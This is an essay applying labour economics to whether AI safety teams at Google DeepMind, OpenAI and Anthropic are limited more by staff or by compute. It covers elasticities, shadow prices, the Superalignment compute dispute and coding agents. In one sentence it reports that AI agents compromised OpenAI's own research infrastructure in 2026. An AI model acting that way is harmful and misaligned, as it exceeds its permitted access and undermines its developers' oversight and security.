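# Shortage of people in AI safety organisations and the difference a new hire makes

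## What does it mean to say that people are the binding constraint?

AI safety work aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Some researchers study how to make AI models behave as their developers intend, or how to detect dangerous abilities before a company releases a model. Others in the field write policy, run training programmes or award grants. Most people in the field work for one of four kinds of organisation. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have safety teams. Governments have set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to test models. Non-profits do research, train newcomers and advise on policy. Funders, mostly philanthropic foundations, pay for much of the work outside the companies.

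These organisations use staff, money, access to AI models, and compute (the computing power to train, run and study models) in very different proportions. Safety teams at AI companies have the fullest set. In a 2026 recruitment notice, Google DeepMind's safety team listed frontier models, information about how the company produced them, and substantial compute as reasons to work there. A small non-profit may have a grant and whatever models are open to the public, and a foundation needs hardly any compute.

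Leaders of AI safety organisations often say they are short of people. In February 2025, the Google DeepMind team called people its biggest resource bottleneck by far and concluded that new hires should expect to make a significant difference. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the kind of shortage, and economics has fairly exact terms for the different kinds.

### Fixed proportions and smooth substitution

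A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding a little of it raises output more than adding a little of any other input. Two different situations fit that definition.

Suppose a team has six researchers and 500 computer chips, and each project needs two researchers and 100 chips. The team can run three projects, which occupy all six researchers and leave 200 chips idle. People are the binding constraint, because two more researchers would allow a fourth project, while another 100 chips would change nothing. Once the team has ten researchers, its five projects use all 500 chips, and an eleventh researcher would have no chips to work with.

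Few research teams are that rigid. Researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully or try ideas on smaller models first. Suppose instead that output equals L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is the number of people and K is the amount of compute. Ten per cent more people then raises output by 6.9 per cent, while ten per cent more compute still raises it by 2.9 per cent. The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 are the output elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one per cent and the other stays the same.

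Staff can have a higher elasticity than compute and still add less output per dollar. Suppose the team spends $20 million a year on staff and $5 million on compute. One per cent more staff costs $200,000 and adds 0.7 per cent to output, while one per cent more compute costs $50,000 and adds 0.3 per cent. Each extra $100,000 therefore adds 0.6 per cent to output if spent on compute and 0.35 per cent if spent on staff. A manager dividing a budget and a graduate deciding where to work can therefore disagree about what this team needs most, and both be right.

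Nobody has settled which of the two situations is closer to real AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out using a formula that covers both. The formula includes the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when inputs work only in fixed proportions, one in the example with exponents above, and higher when one input easily replaces the other. They estimated it from how much compute per employee grew at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, so compute and people looked like good substitutes. But experiments near the scale of the newest models cost more as the models grow, so they repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which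 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for fixed proportions.

The data behind both figures are thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and their headcounts included staff who were not researchers. They also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They studied research on better algorithms in general and did not look at safety separately. Still, the gap between the estimates suggests that a safety team that has to run large experiments on the newest models is probably nearer to fixed proportions than one that can learn what it needs from small ones.

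### Shadow prices and the next hire

The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would be worth to the organisation, whatever the market charges. The team with six researchers and 500 chips could do one more project if it had two more researchers. If each project is worth $1 million to its funder, each extra researcher has a shadow price of $500,000. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, the team gains $200,000 on each one it adds. The shadow price of a chip is zero, however much the team paid for it.

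Development economists use the same idea to find out what holds back a poor region. Santos and Hani (2021) argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that skills are the binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the other things an economy needs alongside them, so a low stock of skills is weak evidence on its own. In Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, workers had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than workers in the rest of the country. Yet they earned 35.8 per cent less than workers elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, which suggests that employers were not competing for scarce skills. The equivalent mistake in AI safety would be to conclude that people are the binding constraint just because the field has few researchers.

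A shadow price applies to the marginal hire, the next person an organisation would add, who can contribute much more or less than the average employee. If ten researchers finish 20 studies a year and the output elasticity is 0.7, an eleventh adds about 1.4 studies, because the marginal product is the elasticity times the average of two studies each. But a software engineer who runs no studies and makes each of the ten researchers 30 per cent faster adds six. A novice who takes up a day a week of a senior colleague's time may add nothing in the first year.

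A manager who is free to move money would shift it between salaries and compute until an extra dollar did equal good in each. (In the example with $25 million to spend, that happens when compute takes 30 per cent of the budget.) If a team has money and its people are still worth more than their pay, something must be stopping it from hiring more of them. The claim that there is a shortage is therefore incomplete without an explanation of what that obstacle is.

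### Four claims behind one phrase

People in the field usually say "talent-constrained", and they can mean at least four things by it.

In the plainest sense, people are the binding constraint when funded posts stay empty. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, just enough for its present costs, and has had to turn down several good people who wrote asking for work. Only the first is short of people in this sense.

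Saying that people are the binding constraint sometimes means that good applicants exist but nobody has time to supervise them. If four senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, the organisation has room for twelve juniors, and a thirteenth would either work unsupervised or take attention from the others. The organisation is short of supervision, which a promising graduate does not provide.

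A third meaning is that adding a paid worker with a particular type of talent to a cause would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. Benjamin Todd defines a talent shortage this way in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), written for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He also puts the definition in terms of elasticities, meaning that output responds much more strongly to the talent than to the money needed to hire it at market rates.

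The last is mainly advice that the field should recruit more widely, by advertising more, offering more training places and doing more to persuade people in other professions to switch.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. A company that has capped its headcount may fill every approved post within weeks and have no vacancies, even though one more researcher would be worth three times the salary. A foundation may search for a year for an events manager whose work would be worth only about what it costs. If an organisation is short of supervisors, recruiting more widely only brings in more applicants it can't take on, unless some of them can supervise. Wider recruiting can also help when every post is already being filled, because if the best researchers achieve many times what typical ones do, a larger pool of applicants raises the quality of whoever gets the job.

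### How the phrase changed

In its early years, effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, had willing people but little money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, an extra $100,000 would have gone a long way around 2012, when the organisation's staff earned about £15,000 a year.

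By 2015 large donors had arrived. Todd's article for 80,000 Hours noted that one of them, Open Philanthropy, might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. It argued that too many people were still taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, and gave AI safety as one example. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Two academic centres had raised grants for safety posts that they might not be able to fill. The skills took many years to acquire and few people wanted to do the research, so Todd thought higher salaries would not help much. Apart from the shortage of people, he reported that some funders doubted whether the research could make progress at all.

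*Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, summarises an essay by Vipul Naik suggesting that organisations complaining of a lack of talent might simply be paying too little. Accounts of the same field also conflict. Todd had heard from the head of Animal Charity Evaluators that groups advocating a vegan diet had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough money to hire them, whereas *EA doesn't have a talent gap* describes the talent gap in animal rights as very large. Both could be right if one meant volunteers and the other meant experienced staff, but the word "talent" doesn't make clear which is meant.

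It also misled people looking for work. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* describes a job-seeker who had heard of "talent gaps" and expected that a generally capable person would find a post in an effective altruism organisation fairly easily. Todd accepted part of the blame. In November 2018 he published 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a list of nine misconceptions. Its central correction was that fields lack specific skills and almost never "talent" in general. For AI, he listed shortages of machine-learning researchers who could define new lines of work, people able to run small non-profits, researchers who could clarify confused questions of strategy, and policy experts with the standing to work in influential government posts. Each also had to understand the long-term risks.

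The narrower the profile a job requires, the harder it is to fill, so a severe shortage may mean that most people cannot help with it. Todd calculates that if a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still turn away at least 70 per cent.

The 2018 article by 80,000 Hours points out that an organisation can be short of both money and people, or of neither if its real limit is management capacity or the lack of a good plan. The article also separates the value of a recent employee from the case for hiring another. Organisations had said in a survey that they would pay a lot to keep their recent hires, but hiring someone new brings costs, delays and the risk of choosing badly. Todd also observed that shortages can ease quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew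 so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, followed that advice about precision in a 2021 post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which described a shortage of engineers specifically. A reader can check that claim against job advertisements, and a software engineer with no record in safety research can act on it. An engineer reading the post later would need to find out whether the shortage still existed.

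### Four tests

Unfilled posts are the most direct evidence of a shortage. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, part of a RAND Corporation study of American engineers and scientists, defined a labour shortage as firms wanting to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. How long a post has been open matters more than how many are open. The safety team at Google DeepMind says that its hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months, so a post that has been open for eight weeks may only mean that interviews are in progress. Vacancy counts also miss posts that an employer would benefit from but has not approved.

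Rising pay is a second sign. Arrow showed why a shortage can persist when demand keeps growing, even though higher pay ends a shortage in the textbook account. In a small version of his model, employers want ten more safety researchers each year. Each $1,000 added to the salary closes one vacancy, either by attracting a candidate or by leading an employer to drop the post. Employers raise pay by $500 a year for each vacancy they have. Vacancies grow from zero and level off at 20. Pay then rises by $10,000 a year, which closes ten vacancies a year while ten new ones open. If employers instead raise pay by $1,000 a year for each vacancy, vacancies level off at ten, and pay still rises by $10,000 a year. In both cases pay stays below the level that would fill every post.

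Pay can also rise for reasons outside the field. Arrow modelled many linked markets that workers can move between, and found that prices eventually rise in all of them, even those where demand has not itself risen. Many safety researchers could work on making AI more capable instead, so their pay would rise with the rest of the industry's even if no safety team wanted more people. Santos and Hani suggest reading pay together with unemployment. High returns to a degree suggest too few skilled people if few graduates are jobless, but poor training or skilled people in the wrong places if many are. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is to compare salaries with the number of qualified applicants who don't find a position.

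One can also ask leaders what they would trade for a hire, as Todd proposed in 2015. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. Later surveys of effective altruism organisations also found large sums. Such answers come closest to a shadow price, but the people giving them don't actually have to give up the money. The professors were also valuing an exceptional colleague, who may be worth many times as much as the next person they could recruit.

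The strongest evidence on whether people are the binding constraint is how output changes when more of them arrive. Santos and Hani count this among their signs of a binding constraint, and they compare Ghana with Thailand to illustrate it. By 2005 Ghana had more schooling per person than Thailand, yet incomes had stagnated in Ghana and boomed in Thailand, so something other than schooling must have been holding Ghana back. If a safety team doubles its staff and its output rises by 20 per cent, the output elasticity of people is about 0.26, and its leaders should look for another bottleneck. The effect of adding people is hard to measure because growing teams usually get more compute in the same years, newcomers take time to become useful, and a count of papers leaves out the safety work that a company does on its own models and never publishes.

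## Why did Google DeepMind's safety team say it lacked people and not compute?

Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on severe harms from advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In February 2025 he wrote a post inviting research scientists and engineers to apply to the team, in which he said that a lack of people was its biggest bottleneck. He also estimated how severe the shortage was, which is unusual in a job advertisement.

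Shah was answering worries that candidates might have, such as bureaucracy, poor engineering tools and too little compute for safety research. He said that a lack of compute was not holding up any of the team's current projects, and that he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. More compute would help, as it almost always does, but the team was much shorter of people. In a footnote, he wrote that he expected an X per cent increase in people to have about ten times the impact of an X per cent increase in compute, for any X between 0 and 25. With larger increases in people, the marginal person could have a negative effect if the team grew quickly enough.

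### The estimate in numbers

Because Shah compares equal percentages, his estimate is about output elasticities. If output is again proportional to L^a × K^b, with L for people and K for compute, a ratio of ten means a = 10b. The ratio also stays fairly steady over Shah's range. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.07, for example, it is 10.1 when X is 2.5 and 10.7 when X is 25.

Shah did not give the team's size in his post. In the discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's August 2024 review of its work, he had said that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on whom one counts. If the team had 40 people, one hire would increase its size by 2.5 per cent and multiply its output by 1.025^a. To get the same gain from compute alone, the team would have to multiply its compute by c, where c^b = 1.025^a. Since a is ten times b, c is 1.025^10, or about 1.28, so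 one hire would raise output as much as 28 per cent more compute. The figure would be 39 per cent for a team of 30 and 22 per cent for a team of 50.

None of this accounts for cost. An extra dollar spent on staff raises output in proportion to a divided by the payroll, and an extra dollar spent on compute raises it in proportion to b divided by the compute budget. The staff dollar therefore raises output by 10 × (compute spending ÷ payroll) times as much as the compute dollar. If each of the 40 people costs $500,000 a year, the payroll is $20 million.

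| Yearly compute spending | Relative to payroll | Cost of 28% more compute | Gain from a dollar on staff ÷ gain from a dollar on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Five times | $28 million | 50 |
| $20 million | Equal | $5.6 million | 10 |
| $2 million | One tenth | $560,000 | 1 |

The last column applies to small changes. Buying 28 per cent more compute runs into diminishing returns, so in the first row it costs 56 times as much as a $500,000 hire instead of 50 times. If the team spent less than a tenth of its payroll on compute, compute would be the better buy even with Shah's ratio unchanged. Shah did not say what Google spends on either, only that neither machine-learning researchers nor their compute is cheap.

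The ratio also doesn't determine how much a new hire adds. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.07, one more person on a team of 40 raises output by 1.7 per cent. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.02, the gain is only 0.5 per cent, even though people still matter ten times as much as compute. So the footnote alone doesn't show that new hires will make a significant difference. They will only do so if a is high, which means the team must have useful work ready for them.

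### Where a ratio of ten could come from

Plentiful compute from Google could explain the team's answer if people and compute are poor substitutes for each other. It can't fully explain the answer under the formula above, because that formula's elasticities stay the same however much compute a team has. Suppose instead that output is 2LK/(L + K), with the units chosen so that a balanced team has equal amounts of both. The elasticity of substitution is then 0.5, which puts this formula between fixed proportions and the formula with exponents. The output elasticity of people divided by that of compute is K/L, so a ratio of ten means that the team has ten times as much compute per person as a balanced team would.

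In that case, adding one person to a team of 40 would increase output as much as adding 32 per cent more compute, which is close to the earlier figure. But no amount of compute could match five hires, because the existing staff could not use it. The output elasticity of people would be 0.91, so a new hire would add nearly as much as an average colleague, and Shah's conclusion about new hires would follow. People would also become less important relative to compute as the team grew. If the team doubled its staff and got no more compute, people would be only five times as important as compute.

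Shah's description of the team's work makes it plausible that the team had plenty of compute. He wanted it to concentrate on research that Google would eventually build into its own practice, or that used a large company's advantages, such as the weights of the best models, confidential knowledge and large amounts of compute. Even though he preferred experiments that need a lot of it, compute was not holding up the team's work. He also thinks that safety researchers can do useful work with little compute. In an online discussion of a hypothetical careless AI company with ten safety researchers among about a thousand, he guessed that the ten might get 0.3 per cent of the company's compute, and thought that would be enough.

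Large experiments take a lot of staff time too. Shah conceded that experiments at Google took longer to repeat and improve than those in his PhD, and that the software libraries broke more often, mostly because his PhD research had not needed massive amounts of compute. He wrote that when compute is a significant part of a company's spending, the company will give up some of its researchers' time to use the compute more efficiently. That makes an extra engineer more valuable, particularly one who improves the tools that everyone else uses. The team had a small engineering group to improve these tools and was recruiting for it.

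The team also had plenty to do. Shah listed six goals for the end of 2025 and guessed that the team would achieve four or five of them in spirit. They included a roadmap for AGI safety, tests of whether a model can act stealthily, and safeguards that work by reading a model's internal activity. Team members chose their own projects, except in work on the company's safety framework, where managers assigned tasks more often. They had to persuade Shah that a project could do some good and find enough collaborators for it to move at a reasonable pace, so a good project can stall because nobody has time to join it. Shah was more likely to suggest working with outside researchers when a project did not need Google's resources. Over the previous year, around ten team members had supervised about 50 such researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

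Perhaps the most important reason is Shah's preference for "roofshots" over "moonshots", or research breakthroughs. He thought that a lot of simple or obvious work would make AI significantly safer, and that the main difficulty was foreseeing the need for it and then doing it well. He expected a steady run of such projects to achieve more than a breakthrough would, and sooner. If he is right, the team can give each new engineer the next task on the list. A team waiting for a breakthrough may gain little from another competent engineer, who is no more likely to have the missing idea than the people already there. Someone who believes that AI safety depends on breakthroughs could therefore accept Shah's account of his team and still doubt that joining it would make much difference.

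The team's record since then gives his approach some support. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that the team had published the roadmap and the tests for stealth. It had also helped deploy probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in production to catch misuse. Another of the six goals was to show that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. The team had not yet published its recent experiments on this.

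### Reasons for caution

The tenfold estimate is one manager's guess about his own team, in a post meant to attract applicants, and Shah offered no data for it. He had an obvious reason to tell candidates that they would matter and to reassure those who feared having too little compute. But he knew the team's projects and compute better than any outsider. His post also warned that too many applicants could do harm, which an advertisement written purely to flatter them would probably have left out.

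Shah was also judging by the projects the team already had. Researchers choose projects they expect to be able to carry out, so a team that can't get a very large amount of compute may never propose the work that would need it. Compute could then limit the team's research without delaying any of its existing projects. The team's deliberate preference for compute-heavy research makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a forum discussion from before Shah's post, one contributor guessed, without being sure, that Anthropic gave its safety teams substantially more compute per researcher than Google DeepMind did. That would be consistent with Shah's account, since a team can have less compute than a rival and still have more than its staff can use. It would be a mistake, though, to apply Shah's ratio to other companies.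 At OpenAI, the amount of compute for safety research was publicly disputed.

The footnote's range extends to growth of 25 per cent, which is ten people on a team of 40. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled in less than two years. Shah did not say over what period growth above 25 per cent becomes risky. If he meant a year, the team had twice in a row grown beyond the range in which he trusted his estimate. The formula with exponents also gives strange results for large changes. It implies that ten hires would be worth more than nine times the team's present compute, which is far outside anything Shah considered.

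To answer the charge that bureaucracy made Google DeepMind unproductive, Shah compared the number of AGI safety papers from different companies in 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about the same number, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. Shah took this as a sign that his team got more done per person. But it could equally mean that a larger team doesn't produce many more papers, which could weaken his claim that the team lacked people. He called the comparison very crude because it ignored the quality of the papers and the work that companies don't publish, and those gaps weaken both readings.

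Most commenters on the post asked how to apply, but one objected that hiring engineers ahead of researchers made safety look like an afterthought, a matter of testing models instead of finding principled ways to make them safe. Shah answered that the new hires would be a small fraction of the team and would correct a minor imbalance, and that he expected to return to hiring a mix of engineers and researchers around the middle of 2025. He told another reader that there were enough applications for the first review alone to take quite a bit of time. A small hiring round with many applicants is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of people, unless the team lacked suitable applicants or approved positions.

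### From finding ideas to building them into Gemini

By the end of 2025, Shah was describing the shortage more narrowly. When Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him in an interview recorded on 4 December which roles were hardest to fill, Shah said the team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but implementation was harder. He said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. Judgement about research still mattered, because someone has to design good tests of whether a safeguard works.

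The reason is how Google builds Gemini, its main family of AI models. All the teams involved have to agree on a single set of model weights, running on a single system that delivers the model to users. Shah guessed that the result had to meet about a hundred requirements, including following instructions, answering quickly, handling many languages and being safe. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly damage another. For instance, training examples that make the model safer may make it worse at something unrelated, and then the team can't use them. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem. Shah concluded that the company could do only a few things for safety at a time, although many more would help.

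Neel Nanda, who leads the team's research on the inner workings of models, had given 80,000 Hours an example a few months earlier of a change that would take a lot of people's time but almost no extra compute. Suppose researchers found the concept of being ethical inside Gemini and wanted to keep it switched on. The extra calculation would be a tiny fraction of what the model already does, but an engineer would have to alter complicated, highly optimised software that many other teams also use. Those teams would then have to work out whether the change affected them, and some would resist it.

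Nanda also said that whether a company adopts a safety technique depends on how well it works, its side effects, how much it adds to the cost of running the model and how hard it is to build in. Academic papers often leave out the side effects. A monitor that catches people planning cybercrime is of little use if it also stops many ordinary users, and somebody has to check whether it does before Google can deploy it.

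Whether more engineers would help depends on what slows implementation down. Suppose each safety change takes two engineers three months, and the teams responsible for Gemini have time to review four changes in that period. A safety team with six engineers could complete three changes. Two more engineers would make a fourth possible, but another two wouldn't increase the total, because the Gemini teams would have no time to review a fifth. The safety team can't increase that review time by hiring.

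Shah said that safety changes take a long time, which more engineers could help with, and also that everyone at the company is busy. He advised people who want a company to adopt something to set out exactly what it needs to do and why none of its other requirements will suffer. Nanda similarly said that busy colleagues are much more willing to accept a finished code change than a request to write one themselves. A good engineer on the safety team can therefore reduce the work that each change creates for the Gemini teams, which gives them time for another, while a researcher who only contributes another proposal adds to their backlog.

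This is a marked change from 2024. In the discussion of that year's review, a reader asked why the team did not focus mainly on practical safety work on current models. Shah replied that other teams at Google DeepMind did most of that work, and guessed that focusing on it alone would slow his own team's research by a factor of about ten. He thought some practical work was worthwhile, partly because the team needed experience for when it would have to put its research into practice. But he did not want it to be the team's main activity while models were still not very capable.

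Two years later, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting its work into production. It had previously avoided Gemini's immediate priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. By July 2026, the team thought progress on current models would carry over to models that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two were probably similar enough. Its new work on what it calls deep alignment depends on close cooperation with the Gemini teams. Adding the probes also turned out to be complex, because they affected many parts of the software that runs the model.

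The team was recruiting again that month, and Farquhar and Shah (2026) told candidates in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that it could accelerate similar work with more people and that a growing share of its effort would go into implementation. They also wrote that the February 2025 answers to common worries mostly still held. Those include the answer about compute, but they did not repeat or revise the tenfold estimate. The team had also taken on more continuing duties, which left it less free to shape roles around the people it hired. Some new staff may therefore be needed only to keep existing safeguards and tests running.

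Strong coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, could change the ratio. Farquhar and Shah mostly wanted to know how productive an engineer would be with these agents. They allowed agents in every engineering interview and expected most candidates who chose not to use them to fail. Agents run on compute, so a team that uses them can turn compute into engineering work, which was much harder to do in February 2025. This should make extra compute worth more to the team and bring the ratio below ten. The ratio might still stay high if the slow part is persuading other teams to accept a change, or judging whether an agent's code is safe to put into Gemini.

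## When does compute hold safety research back more than people do?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. By May 2024, both leaders had resigned, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Leike had said that it had struggled for compute. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that a lack of compute was not delaying any of its projects.

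### Why the plan needed so much compute

OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that was about as good as a human researcher at alignment research, which is work on making AI systems act as people intend. It would then run that system on a huge scale to work out how to align more capable ones.

Two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Wiblin why this would take a lot of compute. Over the previous ten years of AI research, simple ideas had often worked very well once people applied enough compute to them, and he expected the same to be partly true of alignment. For instance, if AI assistants help people judge another system's work, giving the assistants more compute improves the judgements. A program that works out what the parts of a neural network do can cover the largest models if it has enough chips. And once the automated researcher existed, OpenAI could speed up alignment research just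 by running it more.

Leike also said that no existing method was ready to run at that scale. The team therefore needed people first, to find methods worth scaling up, and OpenAI invited machine-learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. Compute ran short within months, although this plan suggested that the team would be short of people in its first year and short of compute only later.

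### What happened to the 20 per cent

OpenAI never made clear what the promise meant. Leike told Wiblin "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to or had ordered. He also said the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, since another team might use much of it to apply a new method to large models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) quotes a source who said the team never learned how the company would spread the compute over the four years. The promise could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

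The promised compute would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the first year's amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total by the fourth year, and 5 per cent would have been 0.6 per cent. When Wiblin raised this problem, Leike answered that the promise should be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, which it increased by much more than a factor of three. He was also fairly confident that the company would provide more compute if his team had a good plan for using it.

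About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a one-line summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. That fits Kahn's account, though such a short summary is weak evidence for an exact figure.

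When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company had treated the team. But they spoke to a journalist despite fearing they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and their accounts matched what Leike wrote under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The refused requests for compute are better evidence of a shortage than a manager's wish for more, because almost any research team would like more compute.

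Superalignment could not get around the refusals by spending its money differently, because managers at an AI company allocate the chips, and a safety team usually can't give up salaries to get more of them. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. By the end the team had about 25 people. Someone who could persuade Altman to release the chips would have been far more valuable than another researcher, who could have worked on something smaller but would have done little for the experiments that were waiting for chips.

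### What companies have disclosed since

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate compute. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the figures Anthropic published for its own compute in one week of July 2026. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

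Anthropic's 6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent OpenAI promised. OpenAI's figure referred to all the compute it had secured by a certain date, including compute used to serve customers, while Anthropic's covers only research and development in a single week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also pointed out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. Six per cent could be ample for a team that mostly reads transcripts and designs tests, but far too little for one that trains large models to see how they go wrong. Judging whether it is enough would require knowing how many requests for compute Anthropic refuses.

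OpenAI quickly made compute available for safety work in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some experiments on models of that class continued, and most of the chips those experiments used in the following weeks went to testing safety and security improvements. The total number of chips in use for such experiments had just fallen sharply, so this doesn't show how much compute safety researchers get in an ordinary month.

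Some safety compute goes into protecting systems already in use. OpenAI says monitoring can take about 20 per cent as much compute as the AI activity it checks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report. A company could therefore use a lot of compute for safety and still leave its safety researchers waiting to run experiments.

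Shah gave no such figure for Google DeepMind, but safety teams clearly compete for compute with uses that earn money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough compute even for its two most important products, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Each chip that a safety team receives would be very valuable elsewhere in such a company, which gives managers a reason to refuse even a good request.

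### Researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers can lack both the chips and the models to run on them. OpenAI acknowledged that they often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. It also wanted to support conceptual work that people can do outside the company. A mathematician working on a theory of when an AI system will behave as intended may need little more than a salary, so compute is the main limit for only some of these researchers.

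A grant can pay for rented chips, but not for the weights of an unreleased model or the records of how a company trained it. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, had to negotiate for that kind of access in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to passages of METR's report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, Anthropic provided internal test scores, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items as too sensitive, and it removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which more analysts or chips would not have prevented.

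### When compute buys labour

In 2023, before today's coding agents existed, Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that recruiting AI to do research scales much better than recruiting people because one only has to buy more chips.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. Over 230 working days that comes to about $550,000, enough to employ another researcher. The top tenth of researchers by use each used at least $23,000 a day, or $5.3 million a year. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than this, but outside researchers without a discount have to pay list prices. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of use, the company's $7.5 million grant would pay for about 14 people to use agents for a year.

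The agents are also getting better. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person oversaw it. Both companies' figures cover all their AI research, and safety research may be harder or easier to hand over.

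Research done by AI agents still needs compute for experiments, and running the agents may use up chips that those experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI models as separate inputs, either of which can hold research back. It also notes that if compute for running models grows much faster than human labour, each extra unit of that compute becomes less valuable.

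How much a team gains from cheap labour depends on how well labour can stand in for experiments. Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, which Whitfill and Wu used for AI research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

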